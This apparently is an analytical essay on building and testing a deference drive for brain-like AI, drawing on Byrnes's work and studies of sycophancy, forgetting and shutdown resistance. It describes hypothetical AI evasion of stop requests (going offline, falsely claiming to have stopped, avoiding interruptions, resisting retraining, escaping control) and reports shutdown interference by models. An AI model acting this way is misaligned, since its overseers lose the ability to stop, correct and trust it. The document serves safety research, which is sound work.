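| Stopping leaves a patient in pain | −20 | 1 | 29 |
| A thousand people want the result | 0 | 100 | 108 |

In the last row, each person adds only 0.1 points, but together they easily outweigh one supervisor. Byrnes thinks people crave approval most from those who seem important to them, such as a boss. Programmers could imitate this by having software recognize the supervisor and make that person's approval count for much more. But if one circuit produced both social rewards, as he thinks it does in the brain, turning down $a$ for everyone else would also make the AI care less about their suffering, so the programmers would have to separate the two rewards.

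Sympathy can also go wrong in ways that affect deference. *Social drives 1* gives the example of slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. An AI might similarly ignore a stop request from a worried supervisor because it expected a successful result to cheer them up. A user who wanted the experiment finished could also exploit the AI's sympathy by exaggerating their distress. An AI can escape its displeasure at someone's suffering by not thinking about them, or by deciding that they are unimportant or doing fine. That might make it easier for the AI to stop while a patient was in pain, but it would also make the AI less likely to tell its supervisor about the patient.

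Strict priority for deference would settle every conflict in the table in favor of stopping. A gate would not always do so, because social rewards can be negative. Suppose the gate cancels the AI's task, curiosity and social rewards whenever it refuses to stop. If stopping would leave a patient in pain, CONTINUE earns 0, but STOP earns 4 for the task, −20 for the patient and 1 for deference, a total of −15, so the AI refuses. To prevent this, designers could cancel the penalty for suffering whenever the AI obeys, but the AI would then have less reason to warn its supervisor about the patient before stopping.

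### Pride and the imagined supervisor

A supervisor who never learns that the AI dodged a stop request won't be angry, so the fear of real disapproval does little to prevent EVADE. Byrnes thinks pride might do more. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), a man named Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and Hugh would be pleased with him. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan seems bad to Alex even if he is sure it would work.

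If the AI lost 10 points for any plan that its imagined supervisor would hate, CONTINUE would earn 3, EVADE 2 and STOP 4 before counting deference. The measured deference reward would add equally to EVADE and STOP, so the AI would stop whatever the deference weight. The reward code wouldn't have to detect the evasion afterward, because the AI would already have judged the plan. But the penalty is still one term in a weighted sum, so larger task rewards could outweigh it. If the task rewards were tripled, EVADE would earn 20 and STOP 12. Byrnes accepts that other considerations could outweigh Alex's pride.

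The imagined supervisor could also be mistaken. One commenter asked what would correct the AI if imagined approval drifted from what was actually good. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work, not proposing a plan. He also notes, following the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, that an imagined supervisor can't easily judge a technical idea that the real one wouldn't understand. Continuing to train the AI's sense of what people approve of might help, but Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether to ever stop that training.

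### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Byrnes expects that rewarding the AI whenever a real person approves of what it has done, though simpler, would teach it something quite different from deference. He argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that if a programmer secretly presses a reward button when they see a robot follow the rules, the robot will come to want people to notice it following the rules.

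Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, gives the example of an AI that wants approval from a person named Hugh. The AI may have been honest only some of the times Hugh approved of it, but Hugh expressed approval every time, so the AI learns to seek expressions of approval. Byrnes also expects the AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because it is already predicting how Hugh will react.

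In the interrupted experiment, such an AI could tell its supervisor that it had stopped but keep working on another machine. It could also promise the user that it would finish. An AI that agrees with whoever is talking may seem very deferential in a test with only one person, because agreeing and deferring look the same there.

#### Evidence from language models

Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Many researchers blame preference training, in which people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier findings that people tended to prefer answers matching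 their own beliefs, and that training on their preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence linking preference training to increased sycophancy doesn't cleanly identify the cause.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. They tested how often a model dropped a correct answer when challenged, agreed with a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows four of their nine comparisons, with sycophancy in percent. In the second stage, the models learned to imitate example answers.

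| Test and model | Basic model | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropping correct answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Protecting self-image, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Agreeing with opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Agreeing with opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Every model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. OLMo 3's largest increase late in training followed a stage that rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, so a task reward may sometimes increase agreement too.

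These results are good evidence against blaming preference training alone. They don't show that approval reward is harmless, because the example answers may also reflect what people like to hear. A brain-like AI would also learn much less by imitation than a language model, so its rewards might matter more.

Flattery may do less harm than many people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, often after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the experts surveyed, 82% had expected the reverse. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.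 Across 102 other models from 17 companies, the average level of sycophancy was similar to the chatbot's, with no upward trend.

More flattery therefore doesn't always win more approval from people, and users who expect slanted advice can allow for it. A supervisor deciding whether to stop an AI may find it harder to allow for slant, since much of the information about what the AI is doing could come from the AI itself.

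Persistent users are another concern. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. Authority was more effective than social pressure at first, but social pressure was more effective when repeated. Under repeated pressure, the average rate of sycophantic reasoning was 57% for Mistral-Small-4 but 11% for Grok-4.2-Reasoning. The models were answering questions, not deciding whether to stop, but a user who kept pleading might similarly wear down an AI that had agreed to obey its supervisor.

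### Goals about the future and commitments about how to act

Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone would be disastrous. An AI that wanted only to maximize pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, and it would have a reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would stop it from pursuing that goal. He hopes Approval Reward would add commitments about how to act, such as being honest and respecting people's wishes. *Reward Function Design* treats pride as a desire of this kind, because it concerns what the AI is doing now, not just how the world ends up. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues both the pessimistic and the optimistic side of whether these commitments would last.

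One worry is that people behave well partly because they might get caught, whereas a superintelligent AI could be certain of getting away with bad behavior. The optimist answers from Byrnes's own experience. Byrnes is uneasy about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. So he seems to be motivated by pride in being honest and correct rather than by the risk of disapproval. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. This evidence is thin because it comes from one person's introspection, and he has never had that kind of power.

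The pessimist also expects goals about the future to prevail gradually. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure while following social norms could gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. An AI could weaken deference in the same way. Suppose it obeys every stop request but each month persuades its supervisor to drop 2% of the remaining reasons for making one. After three years, fewer than half of the original reasons would remain.

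The optimist replies that an AI with commitments about how to act can still consider the future. If it cared about its supervisor's control, it could notice where the monthly changes were leading and reject the whole pattern. Human norms drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single powerful AI could plan. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent, since commitments about how to act seemed safer because they weren't goals about the future. The optimist thinks an AI could care about both how it acts and what happens in the future, as parts of one story about the sort of force it is in the world.

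This is a fair answer to the claim that commitments must be short-sighted, but far-sighted commitments bring back some of the danger. An AI determined to remain deferential next year has a reason to resist a supervisor who wants to retrain it.

The optimist also argues, more generally, that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should have an important effect without overriding the AI's other motives. The pessimist more or less accepts this, but says it isn't much help unless someone knows the right strength.

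The pessimist concedes too much, because the argument shows only that some middle range has an effect. It doesn't show that any setting has all the effects designers want. Suppose the AI loses $k$ points for each unit of suffering it could have prevented but didn't. Its designers want it to give up 5 points of task reward to prevent 10 units of suffering, which requires $k$ to be above 0.5. They also want it to obey a stop request when obeying earns 15 points of deference reward, leaves 40 units of preventable suffering and affects no other reward. That requires $k$ to be below 0.375, so no value of $k$ meets both requirements.

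Doubling the deference reward to 30 would create a suitable range, from 0.5 to 0.75. But if the AI later became able to prevent 80 units of suffering, the upper limit would fall back to 0.375, below the lower limit, and no value would be suitable. Tests on smaller cases would not reveal this problem.

Designers could instead cap Sympathy Reward at 10 points. The original deference reward of 15 would then be enough no matter how much suffering was at stake. But with $k$ at 0.6, the AI would have no more incentive to prevent 1,000 units of suffering than to prevent 17.

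Byrnes concludes only that the problem isn't hopeless in principle and that an AI could still fail by having the wrong balance of motives. The optimist finds some reassurance in people, who have both kinds of motive and don't usually force happiness on others. But a commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggested that people's good behavior may depend on limits, such as those on their intelligence, and that someone could copy an AI's design and remove those limits.

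### A helpful assistant or a truth-seeking AI

Byrnes tentatively favors an AI that wants to find out the truth and tell people, even when they would rather not hear it. It would work out how to protect the world from a rogue superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He says he expects this plan to fail, but all the other plans he can think of seem worse to him.

#### From disliking confusion to valuing honesty

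He suggests one way the AI could develop this motive. It would start with a built-in dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. When someone else explained a difficult idea, it would find the explanation exciting and come to admire that person. Approval Reward would then make it proud to be someone such a person would admire, so it would want to be honest and share what it had learned. The AI's own delight might also affect its sense of how listeners feel, which would make sharing an insight rewarding even when they were less interested.

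Byrnes compares this to a man who loves wine, comes to admire other wine lovers and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. He prefers this route to copying the values of an admired person, because he thinks copying would mostly teach the AI to win that person's approval. The dislike of confusion wouldn't make an AI safe by itself, since any capable agent wants to understand its surroundings, so the social rewards have to turn that dislike into honesty toward people.

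He admits that the route seems convoluted and that he is unsure of the details. The route also fits awkwardly with his advice to turn off curiosity reward once an AI is capable. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that a desire disappears if it stops predicting reward. If pride in honesty depended on continuing delight in understanding, turning off that delight might weaken the honesty too.

#### The case against the assistant

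Byrnes uses "corrigibility" here to mean that an AI wants to help people with whatever they would be doing anyway. He calls aiming for this "strictly worse and harder" than aiming for the truth-seeking AI. One of his reasons is that an assistant that helps with ordinary projects won't prevent a catastrophe, given his assumption that one group already has a brain-like AGI and others will follow within months or a year or two.

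His other reason is about motivation. An AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. Even an AI that takes pride in being helpful will learn what most people consider helpful, which doesn't include arguing with them long after they want to drop the subject. An AI designed to take pride in arguing that way would be the truth-seeking AI.

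The optimist in his notes replies that a helpful AI could assist the people already working on protection from superintelligence, and that more people would join them as the danger became obvious. The optimist adds that a flattering AI could still be useful on tasks whose results people can check. Corrigibility might even be safer, on this view, because a truth-seeking AI could probably convince people of anything, which would be disastrous if its motives were wrong. The pessimist answers that no checkable task is important enough to solve the problem, and that a mistake in building a corrigible AI would be just as disastrous.

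A commenter on the notes proposed making AIs risk-averse instead, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that the same caution could encourage flattery. An AI paid $500 for advice that sounds good might flatter people to secure the money rather than give honest advice they could reject, even if the flattery led to disaster later. The commenter suggested letting the AI act without asking people to approve its plans, which would remove its incentive to please them but also much of their control over it.

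Byrnes's strategic argument depends on his timetable, so people who expect more time to respond have less reason to accept it. His argument about motivation applies more widely, but it is mainly an argument against basing deference on approval or on pride in being helpful. A deference drive could instead penalize refusing requests and tampering with oversight. That drive wouldn't have to make the AI want to please anyone, though the drive would still have to detect tampering.

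A truth-seeking AI would also need deference. Byrnes acknowledges that if it cared too much about the future, it would try to escape control and solve the problem itself. Honesty alone wouldn't prevent that, because an honest AI could tell its supervisor that it was about to go offline and why, and then do it.

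## Keeping the learned value function true to the chosen rule

A brain-like AI compares plans using a learned value function, so a combination rule in the reward code affects its choices only through that function. Suppose stopping is really worth 10 and refusing 9. If the AI underestimates stopping by 0.51 and overestimates refusing by 0.51, it compares 9.49 with 9.51 and refuses.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that most such errors won't last, because a brain-like AI never stops learning. Once it tries something, the actual reward corrects its forecast. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for experiences the AI deliberately avoids. This argument is less reassuring for deference, because going offline may be irreversible and a correction helps only if the AI still remembers it at the next stop request. The evidence on these problems comes from arithmetic, Byrnes's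 theory, and experiments on simulated agents and language models.

### Learning from few stop requests

Stop requests will probably be rare. Suppose the total reward after a request varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 5, and the AI has experienced ten stops and ten refusals. The standard error of each average is about $5/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$. If the true averages differ by 1, the AI has about a one in three chance of ranking them the wrong way round. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 270 examples of each, and few supervisors would want to let a powerful AI refuse 270 stop requests. Nayebi's theorem limits the chance of failure for a given size of error, but the designers still have to make the error small enough.

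This shortage affects a gate most. The AI earns its full task reward for finishing in thousands of ordinary runs, but it has to learn the gate's exception after a refusal from a handful of cases. Until it does, it will probably expect CONTINUE to earn the usual 13 points, when the gated total is only 3, less than the 5 points for STOP. Strict priority is less affected because it compares only deference estimates, which don't vary with the size of the experiment.

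### How task training can overwrite deference

Training a neural network on one situation also changes its output for others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls these unintended changes churn. If thousands of task updates happen between stop requests, the changes could add up.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied a very similar problem in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. A simulated robot arm that had already learned the last two of four tasks had to complete all four in order. While learning the first two, it forgot the last two because it rarely got far enough to practice them. It ended up doing no better than an arm trained from scratch. An AI that learned early on to defer could similarly lose that skill during a long stretch of uninterrupted work.

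Forgetting can happen even when the training material stays the same. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained language models on fixed sets of problems using a version of GRPO. The model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts are all right or all wrong, so the problems it learns from change as it trains. To isolate this effect, the researchers trained fresh copies of the models on successful answers from these runs. In all six comparisons, copies trained on the answers in their original order forgot more than copies trained on them in shuffled order.

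With an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared each mathematics problem's best success rate during training with its final rate. The best rates averaged 28.2 percentage points above the starting level, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end. Its average accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, so checking only the average would have missed the forgetting. An AI's average deference could hide a similar loss if the AI improved in easy conflict cases but forgot how to defer in rare, difficult ones.

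Some lost behaviors are hard to recover. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, a smaller model stopped producing right answers to problems it had once solved, so it no longer earned any reward that could help it relearn them. Similarly, an AI that always refused to stop would never receive the deference reward that might change its behavior.

*RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) both found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate examples. According to *RL's Razor*, the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's behavior on the new task drifts from the original model's. This is only mildly encouraging for a brain-like AI, which would learn by reinforcement but might drift very far over months of work.

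A weighted sum learned as a single total is the rule most vulnerable to overwriting. If a project is worth 1,000 points and the deference margin is 6, a 1% drift in the task estimate is enough to reverse the choice. Under strict priority or a veto, drift in the task estimate can't reverse the choice, but drift in the deference estimate still can.

### Why wider search finds larger errors

An AI that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one that it has overestimated. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $N$ errors is roughly

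$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

This is about $3\sigma$ for a hundred plans and $5.3\sigma$ for a million. The exact averages are slightly lower, at about $2.5\sigma$ and $4.9\sigma$.

Suppose every refusal has a true deference score of 0 and gains 9 points from the other drives, while STOP has a deference score of 1, which the AI estimates correctly. The table uses the formula with $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Refusals considered | Highest deference estimate for a refusal | Deference weight needed for STOP to win |
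|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | About 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.64 | About 25 |
| 100 | 0.91 | About 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.58 | None |

A larger weight multiplies the error along with the true score. Once the AI overestimates some refusal's deference by more than 1, no weight is large enough to rule that refusal out. Strict priority fails at the same point, because that refusal then has the highest deference estimate. A veto with a threshold of 0.8 can fail sooner, because the AI could already find one refusal in a hundred that passes. A veto is therefore the most likely to fail when the AI searches many options, unless its threshold is very strict.

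Real errors are not independent, since similar plans share mistakes, and they need not follow a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the search for a good answer as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores follow bell curves and those of wrong answers are much more spread out, a wider search can make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen. This is worrying for deference, because an AI's estimates are likely to be least reliable for the strange plans that only a wide search would find.

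Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found a large effect in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had a small language model generate up to 512 answers to each question and used a learned reward model to pick one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

More training examples help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, the true improvement available from $M$ comparisons between answers grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, however hard the system searches. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the possible improvement by only about 40%. They tested this with a large reward model as the true judge and smaller models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments.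 $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the results well, but $\ln M$ fitted almost as well in several tests, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

Their result also suggests that the number of plans an AI searches should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. An AI might have millions of examples for its task estimate and a few hundred for its deference estimate, so a search that suits the task estimate could be far too wide for the deference estimate.

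### Shaping desires too closely or too loosely

More accurate estimates would not fix mistakes in the reward code, because the value function learns to match that code. In the interrupted experiment, the deference code gives EVADE the full deference reward. An AI that had learned only from refusals might reject EVADE because it had formed a general dislike of avoiding its supervisor. If it then tried EVADE a few times, its value function would become more accurate by learning that the plan earns this reward, but its behavior would get worse.

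Byrnes calls this over-sculpting in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He thinks it would not work to simply stop updating the AI's desires at some point while it goes on learning facts, partly because an AI that learns to seem honest before it learns to be honest may never pass through a stage with the right desire.

Stopping too early causes the opposite problem, under-sculpting. A concept such as corrigibility is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AI learns. Byrnes asks what a corrigible AI would do if it could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some associations of the word and clash with others. Similarly, an AI that learned to halt one program when asked might later work through thousands of copies and contractors, and what it had learned wouldn't determine which of them a stop request covered.

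People handle such cases by thinking them over and noticing how they feel, which Byrnes says an AI without human social instincts couldn't do. One commenter objected that language models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral situations. Byrnes thinks these situations are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. That may be right, but it gives little guidance about an AI that had learned from both human writing and its own rewards.

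#### When to stop updating

In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents this as a dilemma. If designers keep updating the AI's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations where the reward no longer matches what they intended. If they stop, the AI's understanding will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable but mostly leans toward continuing to update, since people live with the same problem. He hopes the AI would use its own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

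He also corrects his 2025 suggestion that people stay kind to those who are absent partly because the brain updates its social reactions only when someone is present. He now thinks that pausing updates by itself produces phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on the reward responding to the right thing. By the same reasoning, freezing a deference estimate can't make up for reward code that checks only for refusals.

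#### Avoiding the lesson

By never trying an addictive drug, people keep its reward from changing what they want. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration.

This could protect deference. An AI that had come to value its supervisor's control could predict that trying EVADE would earn a reward and so make evasion more attractive to it. It would then avoid trying EVADE, so the fault in the reward code would do no harm.

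The same foresight could protect a dislike of deferring. An AI that wanted to finish its work might schedule its experiments for times when the supervisor was asleep, so that it never received the rewards that would teach it to stop. Its record would contain no refusals, so designers might notice the pattern only if they also tracked how often requests reached the AI.

Byrnes expects AIs to protect their existing desires by default, much as someone leading a disarmament campaign would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want and think of themselves as growing wiser. If he is right about the default, designers would want the AI to value deference before it could foresee the effects of its own training, although its idea of deference would still be crude then.

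### Comparing the remedies

#### Rehearsing conflict cases

Of the methods for preventing forgetting, rehearsal has the best experimental support. Wołczyk and colleagues stored situations from the robot's earlier training and penalized it for responding to them differently. The robot then completed all four tasks 80% of the time. A version that compared the robot with its old policy only in the situations it was currently encountering failed completely, because those situations came from the unfamiliar early tasks. This suggests that designers who want to preserve deference need to rehearse actual stop requests and can't rely on keeping the AI's behavior in ordinary work close to what it was.

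Shen and colleagues mixed past successes into training and favored problems the model rarely solved. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the loss from 17.5 points to 4.5 and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. But some of this evidence may not carry over to a brain-like AI, because Wołczyk and colleagues protected the agent's policy but not its value estimates, which a brain-like AI would use to choose its actions.

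The content of the examples matters too. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) recommends a small set of safety examples that covers many topics. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that language models learn stock refusals of harmful requests quickly and lose them easily. Responses that explained the harm in each request worked better. With a Mistral model, further training raised the rate of harmful answers from 24% to 87% after stock refusals, and from 11% to 70% after explained ones. The increase was about 60 points either way, so the main benefit was a lower rate before the further training. The rate rose clearly less after explained responses in only one of three comparisons.

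Rehearsal can also make a model apply the rehearsed behavior too broadly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained a Mistral model on three tasks in turn and added 500 safety examples to each set of 5,000 task examples. Rehearsing the desired responses made the model comply with harmful requests 51.1 percentage points less often than the original model, but it also refused harmless requests that looked suspicious 53.4 points more often. Too much rehearsal of stopping might similarly make an AI stop when nobody had asked it to.

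Simulated stop requests also risk making interruptions seem more common than they are. In the interrupted experiment, an AI that takes interruptions into account goes offline once the chance of a stop exceeds one in nine, so simulating a request in one run out of five would teach it to go offline. Designers could reduce this risk by simulating only what happens after a request arrives, so that the extra requests don't lower the estimated value of being reachable.

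#### Separate networks and freezing

A separate network for deference would prevent task training from directly overwriting the deference estimate. Dulberg and colleagues' experiment with four needs supports separate networks in general, but it didn't test rare requests. A separate deference network would have very little data of its own. If it borrowed concepts from the main network to make up for this, those concepts could change as the main network kept learning.

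Freezing the deference network prevents further training from altering it, but doesn't stop the concepts from shifting. It also preserves every overestimate, so a search that finds one can exploit it indefinitely. Designers could instead let the estimate change only after real, verified stop requests. The AI would then keep learning about deference without learning from undetected evasions, though someone would have to verify the requests.

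A milder option is to keep the trained model close to a frozen copy. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the Mistral model to match its original outputs on the safety examples, harmful compliance fell by 5.4 points and unnecessary refusals rose by only 5.1. This mostly preserved the original behavior, including its faults, so it would suit an AI that already deferred well. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a general penalty for drifting from the original model did not reliably stop training from collapsing at high learning rates, while rehearsal kept training stable.

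#### Cautious estimates

Neither rehearsal nor freezing deals directly with wide search. Yu and colleagues addressed it by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers and used its prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity. With $\hat r$ as the estimated reward, the cautious score is

$$\hat r - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

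where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a curiosity reward with its sign reversed. At 512 answers, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 81.1%, compared with 71.5% without the penalty. On the harder reasoning tasks, it was 11.0% instead of 1.7%, but choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model altogether gave 22.1%. Caution limited the damage there without making the reward model useful.

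Designers could also train several deference estimates and use the lowest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that combining reward models reduces over-optimization in some conditions. Taking the lowest estimate wouldn't help with EVADE, because the estimates would all learn from the same faulty code and all be at the maximum.

A penalty for unfamiliarity might catch EVADE while the plan was still new to the AI. But stopping on request is also unusual, so the same penalty could make STOP look worse than carrying on as normal. Designers would therefore need to rehearse stop requests first, until stopping was familiar. Byrnes objects more broadly to methods that keep an AI close to familiar behavior, because he expects that a useful AGI will have to invent and carry out new plans. Applying the penalty only to the deference estimate would leave the AI free to value new ideas for its task, but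 under strict priority or a veto, the penalty could still lead the AI to reject most of them.

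## Testing whether task reward erodes deference

Rehearsal, freezing and cautious estimates could all fail without obvious signs, so designers would have to test whether their AI still defers as its rewards and abilities grow. Nobody has run such a test on an AI with a built-in deference drive. Arithmetic and the failures already described suggest how to design one, but the available results come from language models.

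### Building the conflict cases

A single refusal tells designers little, because the AI may have misunderstood the request or had no safe way to stop. They can separate these explanations by running each case in several versions. For the interrupted experiment, these could be:

1. No request comes, and the AI should finish.
2. A request comes when the AI has nothing left to gain from the experiment.
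3. A request comes halfway through, when stopping loses the AI task reward.
4. A request is about to come halfway through, and the AI has a chance to go offline first.

If the AI continues after a request to stop, even when it has nothing to gain, it probably misunderstood the request. If it stops in that case but refuses when stopping would lose it reward, the reward is the more likely cause. Giving the AI a chance to go offline tests for EVADE, and the runs without a request show whether it has learned to stop without being asked.

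The cases should also vary what the AI loses by stopping. An AI that accepts a short pause may still resist permanent shutdown, or refuse to stop an experiment that has just produced a surprising result. Some cases should include a user who pleads with the AI to continue. The instructions should state clearly that a stop request outranks the task, because otherwise a refusal may reflect only confusion about which comes first. Designers should also keep some kinds of case out of training, to find out whether the AI has learned to defer or only to recognize the training cases.

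### Varying one thing at a time

Designers would need to measure the AI's deference before task training. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the training had eroded its deference or it had never deferred at all. A brain-like AI starts out knowing nothing, so they would have to wait to take this baseline until it reliably obeyed requests it could follow without losing reward.

Designers would then train copies that differ in one respect, such as the size of the task reward, the length of training or the horizon. They could vary the search width without retraining. Each setting needs several copies because training is partly random, and a single run might go unusually well or badly.

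Suppose the AI uses a weighted sum with a deference weight of 15, and chooses between STOP and CONTINUE a little erratically. A common model of such choices gives the probability of stopping as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/2}}$$

where $m$ is the margin and the 2 sets how erratic the AI is. The last column of the table shows the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which in this model equal $m/2$.

| Task rewards multiplied by | Margin | AI stops | Log-odds |
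|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 95% | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 5% | −3 |

The percentages fall slowly at first and then sharply, but the log-odds fall in a straight line. A designer who had tested only the first two settings could extend that line and predict trouble at double the reward. The prediction would fail if the AI found a better alternative to stopping, so the designer would still need to test larger rewards.

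The plot's shape also helps to check the combination rule. Raising the task reward shouldn't change how often the AI stops under strict priority, and should make it stop more often under a gate on task reward. If deference falls under either rule, the learned value function probably doesn't reflect that rule.

Testing one factor at a time can miss combined effects. Suppose the margin in favor of stopping starts at 6, larger task rewards lower it by 3, and a longer horizon lowers it by 4. The AI still does better by stopping if only one of these changes is made, but both together bring the margin to −1. Designers should therefore finish with a run that raises all the factors at once.

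### Counting the requests that never arrive

The deference score in the reward code can't be the test result, because EVADE gets the maximum score. In this invented example, the supervisor tries to stop the AI 100 times before task training and 100 times after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests that reached the AI | 98 | 60 |
| Requests it obeyed | 90 | 57 |
| Average deference reward | 0.92 | 0.97 |
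| Attempts that stopped the AI | 90% | 57% |

The AI refused eight requests before training and three afterward, so its deference reward rose. But the supervisor's chance of stopping it fell by more than a third. To detect this drop, someone has to record every attempt to stop the AI, at the supervisor's end, and check the laboratory equipment to confirm that the work ended. They should also count how often the supervisor has a reason to intervene, in case the AI has learned to provoke requests.

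These records must not affect the AI's rewards. If designers based rewards on them, the AI would have a reason to make the equipment look idle, and the test would no longer be an independent check.

### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the AI fails independently with probability $p$ on each trial, it passes all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence comes from

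$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials, this limit is about 1%. An AI that fails on average once in every 1,000 requests would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

The formula assumes independent trials, but ten runs of one case tend to succeed or fail together. If 300 trials consist of 30 cases run ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent trials. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could then be as high as about 5%. Testing new cases is therefore more informative than repeating old ones.

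Detecting erosion also requires enough trials at each setting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deference from 95% to 82%, designers need about 90 independent trials before and 90 after. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the failure rate but is harder to detect, requiring about 760 trials each time.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The language-model experiments closest to these conflict cases involve shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task, even when instructed not to. In some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs.

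Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They argued that the models had instructions to finish the task and to allow shutdown, but that it was unclear which took priority. When they specified that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that clearer and stronger wording made a difference, which supports the ambiguity explanation. But models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it came in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Ambiguity does not easily explain this, since models normally learn to give the system prompt more authority.

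Resistance under unclear instructions would still be a problem, because real supervisors are often unclear. But it isn't evidence that task reward erodes deference. To test that, researchers have to compare a model at different stages of training or with different rewards.

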